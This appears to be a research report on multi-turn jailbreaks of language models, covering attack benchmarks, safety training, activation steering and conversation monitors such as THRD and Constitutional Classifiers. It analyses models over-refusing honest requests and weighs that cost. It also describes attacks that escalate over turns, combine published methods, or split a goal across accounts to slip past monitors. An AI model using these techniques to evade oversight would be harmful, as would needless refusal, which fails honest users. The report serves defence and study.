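The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the attacks used to test it. Song and colleagues report that MultiBreak's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini was up to 34.6 percentage points higher than that of the next most effective multi-turn collection. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the difference was up to 54 points. If two developers report different rates, the gap could therefore come from the collections they used rather than from their models.

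Cisco's figure for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's results for Astra therefore can't show which model performs better. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. The table shows *MT-JailBench* results for two generations of OpenAI models, using the benchmark's small limit of ten exchanges and counting only successes that all three judges accepted.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 67.3% | 18.3% |
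| X-Teaming | 59.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 17.6% | 7.6% |

All five attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5. This is good evidence that OpenAI's systems became harder to manipulate over several turns, although the improvement may come partly from filters around the model. The tasks also come from HarmBench, which had been public for more than a year when GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI could have prepared for similar requests.

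The researchers combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's ways of revising them and deciding when to retry, and called the resulting attack CrescendoX. It had the highest success rate of the three attacks on 19 of 21 models, including most of the proprietary ones. It beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3.5 Flash. A system that resists the original Crescendo may therefore still fail against an attack that combines published methods.

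Stronger attackers are one reason to prefer adaptive tests over fixed ones. Conley and Chang cite work by Ren and colleagues, which found that models with greater general ability tend to score higher on fixed adversarial prompts. Resistance to adaptive attackers was much less closely tied to ability, so an improvement in that resistance is more likely to reflect a real change in safety.

### Whether reasoning helps

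Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. On Grok 4.1 Fast, turning this on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. The rate for single-message attacks fell less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. Conley and Chang used the same attacks in both settings, and the 45-point drop is far too large to be chance.

Xiaoxue Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, found that attack success rates were often higher when a model used more reasoning effort.

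The findings may not conflict. Cisco tested one model with and without reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues compared levels of reasoning effort. A little reasoning could help a model detect an attack, while a lot more could help it carry out the request. The effect could also depend on how the developer trained the model to use its reasoning. Neither result shows which explanation is correct.

Reasoning might help because, according to OpenAI, its models learn to apply the company's rules while they reason, which makes them better at resisting attempts to get around those rules. In a long conversation, a model could reason about the effect of granting the latest request and notice, for example, that a staff rota would reveal the week of the sale.

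The Grok results fit this idea, because reasoning helped more in conversations than against single messages. If reasoning had only made each reply slightly safer, five independent tries, each with a 23.98% chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 75% of the time, above the measured 43.47%. But reasoning might have made Grok reliably refuse certain requests while leaving it weak on others, in which case extra tries would add little. The two tests also used different attacks.

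Kariyappa and Suh found that models can recognise a conflict when asked, even if their replies ignore it, which gives this explanation some support. But correct reasoning didn't always prevent a violation in their tests.

Safety training might matter more than reasoning in general. In Chua and colleagues' comparison, training Llama-3.1-8B to write out its safety reasoning nearly eliminated successful dilemma attacks but greatly increased over-refusal. The training changed more than whether the model reasoned, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed. The increase in over-refusal raises the possibility that Grok resists more attacks with reasoning on because it refuses more requests of every kind. Cisco's results cover only attacks, so they can't rule this out.

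There are also several reasons why more reasoning might raise attack success:

- The model may produce a more complete answer when it does comply. A judge that requires usable detail would then count more successes, even if the model refused just as often.
- A persuasive story may have more influence when the model spends longer thinking about it. Liu and colleagues' dilemmas worked well on QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning, but they didn't test the same model with reasoning off.
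- The reasoning may contain harmful material that the final reply leaves out. Whether this counts depends on what the judge and the attacker can see.

None of the studies above tests these explanations separately. An experiment could separate them by running the same scripted conversations on one model at every reasoning setting. The judge would see only the final replies and score refusals separately from how complete the answers were. Harmless conversations of the same length would show whether the model had become safer or just more likely to refuse. A second run, with an attacker that adapts to the model's new behaviour, would show whether the benefit lasts.

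Testers can't compare results with and without thinking on every model. Help Net Security reports that developers cannot turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5, though they can adjust how much effort the model applies. Testers can still compare low effort with high effort on such models.

Conley and Chang want providers to document how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. Until they do, the shop should test its assistant at the exact setting it plans to use, and test it again before changing that setting. Turning reasoning off, which the shop might do to save money or speed up replies, doubled the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

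## Training models to hold a limit across turns

A developer who finds that a model abandons a limit over several turns can train it further on whole conversations. Three projects have done this with small open models, and the attacks they trained against then succeeded at most about half as often. It is harder to show that such a model also resists other attacks and still helps honest users.

### Why single-message training may not carry over

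A model that has learned to refuse "When is the sale?" may not have learned to refuse questions about staff rotas. Shen and colleagues cite Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, who call this problem mismatched generalisation, in which a model can handle many kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built an attack that exploits this gap. In ActorBreaker, which some papers call ActorAttack, the attacker asks about people, books or organisations connected with a harmful goal and works towards the goal from there. The messages look like ordinary questions, so training a model to refuse blunt requests gives it few examples that resemble them.

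Training on conversations can leave a similar gap if it covers only the last turn, which *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as common practice. The earlier replies in such examples are fixed text, so the model never learns to change them, even when an earlier concession made the last request hard to refuse. In use, the model writes its own earlier replies, which differ from those in the examples. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift.

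Single-turn training still helps against multi-turn attacks. Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a training method that interrupts harmful output. Training on single-turn examples cut the success rate of the ActorBreaker attack from 78% to 28%. Training on multi-turn examples instead cut it to 16.5%, so most of the reduction in this test didn't require conversations in the training data.

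### Building the training conversations

The three projects are SafeMTData, from Ren and colleagues; XGuard-Train, which Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, built with their attack of the same name; and MTSA, short for Multi-Turn Safety Alignment. They all follow roughly these steps:

1. Choose a set of harmful goals. Ren and colleagues removed any that overlapped with HarmBench, which they used for testing.
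2. Have an attacker model pursue each goal in conversation with a target model.
3. Find a turn at which the target's reply is unacceptable, ideally the first.
4. Write a better reply for that turn.
5. Mix in harmless material, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

| | SafeMTData | XGuard-Train | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 600 | 10,000 | 2,073 |
| Attack conversations | 1,680 training examples | 30,000, of which training used 14,000 | New ones in each of three rounds, from 600 goals per round |
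| Better reply | A refusal written by another model | A refusal | A safer rewrite at first, later the model's own safer attempts |
| Harmless material | Two general examples for each attack example | A general training mix | 3,000 harmless prompts |
| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |

The third step largely determines what the model learns. In the staff-rota example, the first reply that reveals anything is the one that hands over the rota. Suppose the customer then asks which day on it is busiest. If the judge marks only the answer to that question, the model learns that handing over the rota is fine. Marking the opening reply about how shops plan sales instead teaches the model to refuse general questions about retail.

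*MUSE* (2025) also collects risky turns that come before the harmful reply. It finds them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a conversation. A turn counts as high-risk if its accumulated risk Q divided by its number of visits N exceeds a threshold. The model then rewrites its reply at that turn and is trained to prefer the rewrite. This could stop an attack earlier, but the search explores only attackers' conversations, so it may flag turns that rarely lead to harm with most users.

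General chat data may not correct this, because little of it looks like an attack. Harmless conversations structured like the attacks should work better, such as a shopping plan that grows for six turns but never involves the sale. The IH-Challenge training set included harmless look-alikes for the same reason.

The training conversations are also short, averaging about five turns in SafeMTData and XGuard-Train and stopping at five in MTSA. A model trained on them gets no practice at keeping a secret at turn 20. If an example ends with the refusal, the model also gets no practice with a customer who argues back.

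### Learning from how a conversation ends

MTSA trains the attacker and the target alternately, so that the target keeps facing new attacks. The attacker, a copy of the small open model Zephyr-7B, learns to write out its thoughts before each message. When the target gives a harmful reply, the method produces a safer alternative and continues the conversation from both versions. It then scores how each conversation ended for both harm and helpfulness.

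Call the two replies a and b. If p is a reply's probability before the update, p′ its probability afterwards, and R the score of the ending it led to, training minimises

{(1/η) [ln(p′(a)/p(a)) − ln(p′(b)/p(b))] − [R(a) − R(b)]}².

The constant η controls how strongly a difference in scores changes the model. Suppose reply a declines to write the real rota and offers one for an imaginary shop, while reply b writes the real one. The conversation with a ends with a score of 0.9, and the one with b ends with −0.1. With η at 1, the expression reaches zero when the odds of choosing a over b are about 2.7 times what they were.

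A reply that looks harmless can therefore get a low score if it enabled a leak two turns later. But the score also depends on who continues the conversation, which is a weakness because an attacker and an honest customer will use the same rota differently.

Guo, Li and colleagues estimate that the method uses about a fifth more tokens than training on the last turn alone (2,158 against 1,792), mostly to generate the extra endings.

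### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table shows attack success rates before and after training. For XGuard-Train, "before" means the same model trained only on the general mix.

| Training | Model | Attack | Used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | Llama-3-8B | ActorBreaker | Yes | 78.0% | 32.0% |
| SafeMTData | Llama-3-8B | Crescendo | No | 60.0% | 12.0% |
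| SafeMTData | Llama-3-8B | X-Teaming | No | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| XGuard-Train | Qwen-2.5-7B | X-Teaming | Yes | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| XGuard-Train | Qwen-2.5-7B | ActorBreaker | No | 21.4% | 18.2% |
| XGuard-Train | Llama-3.1-8B | ActorBreaker | No | 44.0% | 18.9% |
| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | MTSA's own attacker | Yes | 74.5% | 23.5% |
| MTSA | Llama-2-7B | MTSA's own attacker | Yes | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | ActorBreaker | No | 43.5% | 12.5% |
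| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | RedQueen | No | 57.5% | 19.5% |

Ren and colleagues tested their training only against their own attack. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the same data, SafeMTData, and tested it against Crescendo and X-Teaming. Their model resisted Crescendo well but did not resist X-Teaming at all. A developer who had tested only Ren and colleagues' attack and Crescendo would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

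X-Teaming had an advantage because it could try ten plans for each goal, with up to seven turns, and repeatedly rewrite messages that set back its progress. In a smaller test without rewriting, its success rate on the same model rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight. Rahman and colleagues had also chosen the attack's settings by testing them on the same model, so the 91.8% is the table's only result for an attacker tuned to the finished defence.

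Ren and colleagues cut ActorBreaker's success rate to 34% with 500 safety examples, but using 1,680 lowered it by only two more points. More varied attacks may matter more than additional examples of one attack. When Qwen was trained on XGuard-Train, whose attacks use many different personas and plans, X-Teaming succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for SafeMTData. However, X-Teaming had generated XGuard-Train's data. SafeMTData likewise did better against ActorBreaker because that attack had generated its data.

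It is unclear how well training on XGuard-Train protects Llama-3.1-8B against the X-Teaming attack. The paper's text gives an attack success rate of 22.6%, down from 80.5%, but its table gives 52.2% for an attacker with up to 50 plans and ten turns. The 22.6% may come from the same smaller attack budget as the 80.5%. If so, the larger budget more than doubled the attack's success rate against the trained model. Rahman and colleagues didn't retune the attack for this defence in their main comparison.

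MTSA has the best results on unfamiliar attacks, but only on Zephyr. It also reduced unsafe replies to single messages in one test set from 24.5% to 11.5%, so training on conversations can improve single-turn safety. MART is an earlier method that alternates in the same way but uses single-message attacks. MTSA's attacker still succeeded 48.5% of the time against Zephyr trained with MART.

In alternating training, the attacker's last round uses conversations with the target as it was before the target's final update. Guo, Li and colleagues didn't train a new attacker on the finished model, so their results don't show how well it resists an attacker that adapts to it. OpenAI's researchers ran that test on their instruction-hierarchy training, and the attacker's success rate kept rising. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, argue that retraining can't easily cover every path an adaptive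 attacker might take, and propose an external monitor instead.

### Separating harmful and harmless activity

Fine-tuning on refusals trains a model's output, while representation-based methods such as circuit breakers train the internal activity that precedes it. On harmful examples, circuit-breaker training pushes this activity away from its original pattern so that the model can no longer continue the harmful text properly. On harmless examples, it keeps the activity close to the original.

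Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their classifier scored harmful replies as less harmful when they came after several turns. This may explain why circuit breakers benefit from training on conversations, since a model trained on single messages may learn to interrupt a pattern that a conversation doesn't produce. Ren and colleagues' comparison supports this. On the same multi-turn data, circuit breakers reduced ActorBreaker's success rate to 16.5%, compared with 32% for ordinary fine-tuning.

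The difficulty in training a model to hold a limit across turns is deciding where the harmful part of a conversation begins. The early turns of an attack often match the early turns of an honest conversation word for word. If the harmful set includes those turns, training pushes the model away from honest conversations as well as attacks. If the set starts too late in the conversation, the model still makes the concessions that lead up to the harmful reply.

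Ren and colleagues tested the multi-turn version only against their own attack, didn't adapt that attack to get around the defence, and report no over-refusal test. Human testers beat the ordinary version on about half of the MHJ tasks, and in Chua and colleagues' comparison it greatly increased refusals on two of three sets of harmless requests. Multi-turn examples might reduce either problem or make the over-refusal worse.

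### Adjusting activity at run time

Activation steering pushes a model towards a behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations as it writes, without changing its weights. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make a model refuse and then offer a safe alternative.

They find a refusal direction by averaging the model's activity on harmful prompts that it refuses and subtracting the average on harmful prompts that it answers. A gate then measures how closely a new input's activity matches this direction in each layer. If the average match is above zero, steering begins. At word-piece i of a reply that can have at most T, the strengths of the two pushes are

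refusal: r₀(1 − √(i/T)), and alternative: a₀(1 + √(i/T)),

where r₀ and a₀ are the starting strengths. A quarter of the way through the maximum length, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards an alternative has grown by half.

Kwon and colleagues tested the gate in a small multi-turn experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They placed a harmless question on a related topic, with the model's answer, before each of 200 harmful prompts. The gate fired on 93.0% of the harmful prompts when they were given alone and on 89.5% when they followed the harmless exchange, a difference of seven prompts.

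This result is narrow because the test had only one earlier turn, and the last message was still the plain harmful request, so nothing escalated. The test also counted how often the gate fired, not how often attacks succeeded. The gate measures whether the model already leans towards refusing, and a manipulative conversation wears down that tendency. If the attacker has weakened it enough, the gate won't fire in the conversations where the shop most needs it.

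ALTSTEER barely changed how often models refused. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1's refusal rate went from 93.5% to 92.3%. On XSTest, Llama complied with 93.6% of the harmless requests both with and without steering, and Qwen2.5's compliance fell only from 96.8% to 95.2%. Over-refusal stayed low, but the method changes the form of refusals more than their number. The steering directions came from one set of harmful prompts and also worked on three others, all of them plain requests. Kwon and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who adapts to the gate. The method is available only to those who run the model themselves, not to a shop that rents one through an API.

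### The cost to honest users

SafeMTData's paper gives no over-refusal rate, only scores for general ability. After training on SafeMTData, Llama-3-8B solved 73.3% of grade-school maths problems, down from 77.9%, and 52.4% of programming problems, down from 58.5%, while its general knowledge score held steady. Rahman and colleagues found a much larger loss on Qwen-2.5-7B, whose maths score fell from 70% to 33% after training on SafeMTData, compared with 63% after training on XGuard-Train.

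With XGuard-Train, Llama's error score on XSTest rose from 24.0 to 28.0, while Qwen's fell from 34.9 to 27.8. The paper defines this score as 100 minus "refusal accuracy" and lists it beside the attack success rates, so it may not measure over-refusal alone.

MTSA reports contradictory results on over-refusal. Its table shows false refusals on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1% for Zephyr and from 34.0% to 25.2% for Llama-2, while its text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. MTSA's reward for helpfulness makes a fall plausible, but a developer should measure over-refusal again before relying on that result.

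These XSTest figures all come from single messages. A model that had learned to distrust any conversation that gradually becomes more specific could pass XSTest and still refuse to help a customer plan a month's shopping. The same limitation applies to the over-refusal results for ERR, the defence against dilemmas.

Even a small increase in wrongful refusals matters because honest conversations far outnumber attacks. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and training cuts attack success from 50% to 20% but raises wrongful refusals from 3% to 5% of honest conversations. In a million conversations, the training prevents 300 successful attacks and causes about 20,000 extra wrongful refusals, or 67 for each attack prevented. That could be acceptable when the model might otherwise help someone make a weapon, but almost certainly not when it is protecting the date of a shop's sale.

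### What the trained reply should be

The SafeMTData and XGuard-Train datasets teach models to refuse. A flat refusal reveals little, and on many models it makes the next refusal more likely. This can harm an honest customer who next asks about today's prices, because the model may refuse that request too. A flat refusal also doesn't tell the customer what the assistant can do.

Explaining a refusal helps an honest customer rephrase the request, but a detailed reason, such as a quoted rule, gives an attacker something to argue with. The explanation should therefore name only the subject the assistant won't discuss.

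Offering a safe alternative is the most useful reply to an honest customer, but also the easiest to get wrong. Kwon and colleagues measured this on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B by steering the model towards refusal, alternatives or both.

| Steering | Replies offering an alternative | Share of those that leaked harmful detail | Replies offering a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
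| Refusal only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternatives only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Both (ALTSTEER) | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

ALTSTEER nearly tripled the share of replies with a safe alternative, but the share of all replies whose alternative leaked something harmful also rose, from about 2% to about 13%. Beginning with a refusal made leaks less common but didn't eliminate them. On Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives most of the time, steering brought no improvement and slightly increased leaks.

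These are single-turn results, and none of the studies above measures how the form of a reply affects the next turn. Offering an alternative is probably riskiest in later turns, because it leaves related, helpful text in the history for an escalating customer to build on. For example, after the assistant writes a rota for an imaginary shop, the customer can ask it to put in the real staff. The model therefore needs to learn to refuse the second request even though it has just helped with something similar.

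In the shop example, a well-trained assistant would decline in one sentence and offer help that doesn't depend on the secret. If it offers to write a rota for an imaginary shop, the customer should choose the sale date, because an assistant that invents a date may avoid the real one. Fairoze and colleagues showed that an observer can detect such avoidance.

Training examples could also continue past the refusal. In one version, the customer accepts the offer and the assistant helps. In another, the customer argues that the rule doesn't apply, and the assistant gives the same answer. In a third, the customer moves on to delivery times and the assistant answers normally. Scoring the whole conversation, as MTSA does, would then reward a model for both holding the limit and staying useful afterwards.

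## Monitoring whole conversations and responding to alarms

Even a well-trained model will sometimes give in to manipulation, so a business may add a monitor that raises an alarm. The manipulation a monitor can catch depends on how much text it receives at once. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels: one turn, one conversation, and several linked conversations.

### What becomes visible at each level

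| Pattern | One message | One conversation | Linked conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dichotomy | The two-option wording | A run of questions that keeps halving the possible dates | The same questions spread over several chats or accounts |
| Scope creep | Usually nothing | The distance between the first task and the latest one | Parts of one task requested in separate chats |
| Goalpost-moving | A claim that the rule has changed | The refusal before the claim, and what the assistant really said | A new argument in each new chat |

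A monitor that reads single messages can spot a two-option question, but "first or second half of the month?" has the same form as "delivery or collection?", so it would also have to recognise that the subject is secret. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that many deployed safety filters classify the unsafe content a model produces, so they provide little signal about the steps that lead to it.

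Even a monitor that reads each conversation perfectly can miss some attacks. In a session-splitting attack, the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. In one method that Li and colleagues review, the attacker splits a harmful program into ordinary-looking functions, requests them separately and assembles the code afterwards. In the shop's case, an attacker could use five accounts to ask one narrow question each about the sale date.

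Attackers can also explore several branches of one conversation at once, dropping those that meet refusals. A monitor that treats each branch as a separate conversation will miss that the branches are part of one search. Li and colleagues reach these conclusions by reasoning, because they found no implementations of either attack that suited their controlled experiments. Brown and colleagues' simulations provide one of the few measurements available, a detection rate of about 66% for attacks divided among accounts.

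### What linking costs in privacy

Facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) applies this old finding from privacy research to what an assistant discloses over a conversation. The finding applies equally to the monitor's own records. If a customer asks a shop about gluten-free food in one chat, a pram in another and delivery to a new address in a third, linking the chats gives the shop a profile that the customer never chose to provide.

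Linking also needs an identifier, such as a login, a payment card or a network address. A strong identifier reveals more about every customer, but a weak one can link different people by mistake. People in the same office often share a network address, so two of them asking innocent questions about next month could look like one persistent attacker.

The shop could store suspicion scores and delete the text, but five narrow questions might each score close to zero. The shop knows which secret it is protecting, so it could instead store only the dates its assistant has ruled out for each account, and delete the list after the sale. A company that provides a general model can't keep such a list, because it doesn't know in advance which facts an attacker will combine.

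The loss of privacy falls mostly on honest customers, since an attacker can open new accounts. A provider may reasonably accept that loss to stop weapons development, but it is hard to justify to protect a sale date.

### How a monitor arrives at a score

A classifier can monitor a conversation by reading its full history. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes how it can do this live, by calculating a risk score from the conversation so far after each message and raising an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. Some training sets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user tried to manipulate the model, while others do so only if the model complied. A classifier trained on the second kind may not raise an alarm until the model has already complied.

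A general language model can do the same job without special training. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the model receives a written definition of a forbidden category and the whole conversation. It has to check each criterion, compare its conclusion with examples and revise the conclusion if the examples disagree with it. The shop could write such a definition for attempts to learn the sale date.

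Another design keeps a running risk score. Mishra and colleagues combine three signals:

risk(t) = α · drift + β · accumulation + γ · compliance,

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose. Accumulation measures how much sensitive information has come up, and compliance rises when the model's refusal rate falls. These signals roughly match scope creep, narrow questions and goalpost-moving, but a shopping plan that grows from two guests to eight also drifts.

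The weighted sum performed poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60 on the researchers' own synthetic conversations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A small trained model did much better, with an AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations from outside its training data. On the same conversations, the ready-made monitor Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and another, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997.

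Those results may overstate how well all the monitors work. The attacks came from one collection, CoSafe, and the harmless conversations from another, so a monitor could score well partly by telling the collections apart. Mishra and colleagues describe the attacks as human-written, whereas Giarrusso and colleagues describe CoSafe as dialogues that GPT-4 generated. The researchers did remove a simpler flaw. In the original CoSafe data, gradual attacks all had three user messages and direct attacks all had one, so counting messages was enough to tell them apart perfectly.

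A monitor can also have a model summarise what the user seems to want, then judge that goal. The summary helps the monitor interpret messages such as "now add the dates", which mean little alone. However, users can mislead the model by stating a false goal. For example, a customer can shape the summary by opening with a claim that they are organising a staff party.

The last design uses signals from inside the target model. Some require almost no extra compute, because the model already produces them when it processes and generates text. As with activation steering, only someone who runs the model can use these signals.

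### THRD step by step

Ma and colleagues built THRD to add up risk over a conversation without retraining the target model. At each turn it works as follows:

1. One module scores the new message from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous). Call this score R.
2. Another reads the history, infers the user's intent and strategy, and labels the conversation safe or unsafe.
3. A third judges whether the model's reply might help someone cause harm. It runs only in certain cases, such as when R is in the middle of the range or the conversation is already long.
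4. A decision module combines R with the two judgements from the previous turn.

The combined score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αh² + βe²).

Here h is a fixed positive number if the history looked unsafe and zero otherwise, and e is defined the same way for the last reply. The constants α and β set their weights. The bracketed term shrinks as R grows, so history matters most when the new message looks innocent.

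THRD answers normally if F is at most 2, answers under safety constraints if F is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above that. If a customer with a clean history sends a message that scores 2, F is 2 and THRD answers normally. If the square root is 2.4, F is 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8, and THRD refuses the same message.

THRD adds a penalty if the score F has not fallen over three consecutive turns. As written, the rule includes scores that stay level, so a long harmless conversation can incur the penalty. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation.

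The table shows attack success on HarmBench requests. The Tempest attack explores a tree of possible conversations. PROACT is an existing defence that Ma and colleagues applied separately at each turn.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | PROACT | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 100% | 63.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tempest | 84.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Teaming | 86.7% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
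| Llama-3-8B | Tempest | 84.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Against Tempest, checking turns separately worked almost as well as checking them with the conversation history. The history mattered more against X-Teaming, whose success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1% when the history module was removed. THRD refused only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first turn, but it stopped nearly all of them by the third.

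The order of the earlier turns seems to matter much less than their content. Shuffling the history raised Tempest's success only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. With 100 test requests, such small differences are weak evidence that the module uses the order, though Ma and colleagues take them as confirmation.

THRD takes about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, on a single consumer graphics card, and spends most of that time reading the conversation history. Customers asking a shop's chatbot for a price probably wouldn't wait that long. General ability fell by at most 1.5 points, and wrongful refusals on XSTest rose by 2.8 points on each model. XSTest can't measure the harm done when one false alarm ends a long, honest conversation.

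The third module's timing is a serious weakness when the model is protecting a secret, because the module judges a reply after the customer has received it and can only raise the score for the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, which is plausible when the attacker wants a complicated harmful procedure but not when the secret is a date. They also acknowledge that an attacker who designs messages around THRD's prompts or scoring might do better.

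### Whether a gradient signal survives a conversation

A gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its output. GradSafe, an earlier detector, pairs a message with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient for that reply. Unsafe messages tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a message by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe messages. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

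Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, extended this method to conversations. They scored the user's messages in groups of consecutive messages and kept the highest score. They compared the 537 human-written MHJ attack conversations with 183 polished synthetic conversations on everyday subjects and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

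On Llama-3.1-8B, with groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, so realism and length both contribute to the gap. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept because real traffic includes them, so not every flag was a false alarm.

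The detector's AUC fell from 0.81 when it scored one message at a time to 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. Sheta and Masoudi suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal. Even at its best, the detector caught only 51% of attacks when it flagged 10% of WildChat conversations.

The detector failed on automated Crescendo attacks. For the 149 that had succeeded against the model, the AUC was 0.50, or chance level, when it scored single messages. With groups of three the AUC was 0.31, so the attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary conversations. The detector reads only the user's messages, and in Crescendo the harmful content mostly appears in the model's replies. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC for the human attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59, and scoring all the messages together worked best.

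So the gradient signal persists in some conversations on one small model, but not in the attack that most resembles scope creep. The study shows that joining user messages into one text is a poor way to supply context, at least for this kind of detector on Llama. It doesn't show that context is useless to every monitor.

### Production classifiers that read exchanges in context

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested two filters with and without the conversation history. Only their own filter managed to catch attacks without flagging harmless conversations, and only when it ran on GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5.

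Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a production system. The earlier design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers could get past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the input. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing it.

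Human testers then tried to find jailbreaks that worked on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell by about half, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The time testers needed is a better sign of improvement. They took 100 hours to find the one jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the new design, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the old design.

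The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by screening every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the target model's internal activity. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe sends on about 5.5% of exchanges, and that the final decision weights the probe at 55% and the external classifier at 45%. The final version adds about 1% to the computing power needed, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

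In a trial that scored real traffic without acting on it, the system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation. The flags would include any real attacks, so this isn't strictly a false-alarm rate, though some accounts call it one. During more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, though one may still exist. Specialists outside the paid testing programme found such jailbreaks in an intermediate version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

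These are the best published results for a monitor in real use, but they cover only one field, where the classifier can recognise forbidden content once it has the context. A sale date that must be kept secret is harder to recognise because it looks like any other date. The tests also don't cover attacks that spread harmless-looking questions over separate conversations.

### Why most alarms are false

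Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations raises

0.90 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 alarms.

Only 900 of the alarms, or about 8%, are real. At three minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take about 545 hours. Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When attacks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate therefore helps reviewers far more than raising the detection rate.

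The share of alarms that are real also depends on the subject. In the traffic studied in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, 0.88% of conversations involved harassment. At that rate, 44% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The researchers tested on 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations per category, then reweighted the results to match real traffic. Without reweighting, the share of real alarms could look much too high. If the 200 were all real cases and the 1,000 all harmless, this monitor would raise 180 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real.

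Checking at every turn adds more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-turn conversation is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%,

assuming the errors are independent. In the example above, that would mean nearly 20,000 false alarms if every conversation had 20 turns. To keep the rate at 1% per conversation, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of turns. Real errors tend to cluster, because a customer who mentions something suspicious at turn 3 often mentions it again at turn 4. Fewer customers then suffer false alarms, but the same ones suffer them repeatedly.

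### What to do after an alarm

| Response | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Closer check by a stronger monitor | Almost any alarm | It repeats the mistake, or its delay tells the attacker what triggered it |
| Narrower answer | The subject is allowed but some detail isn't | The remaining detail still gives something away |
| Restated rule | The conversation is drifting, or the user disputes a rule | The model breaks the rule despite the reminder |
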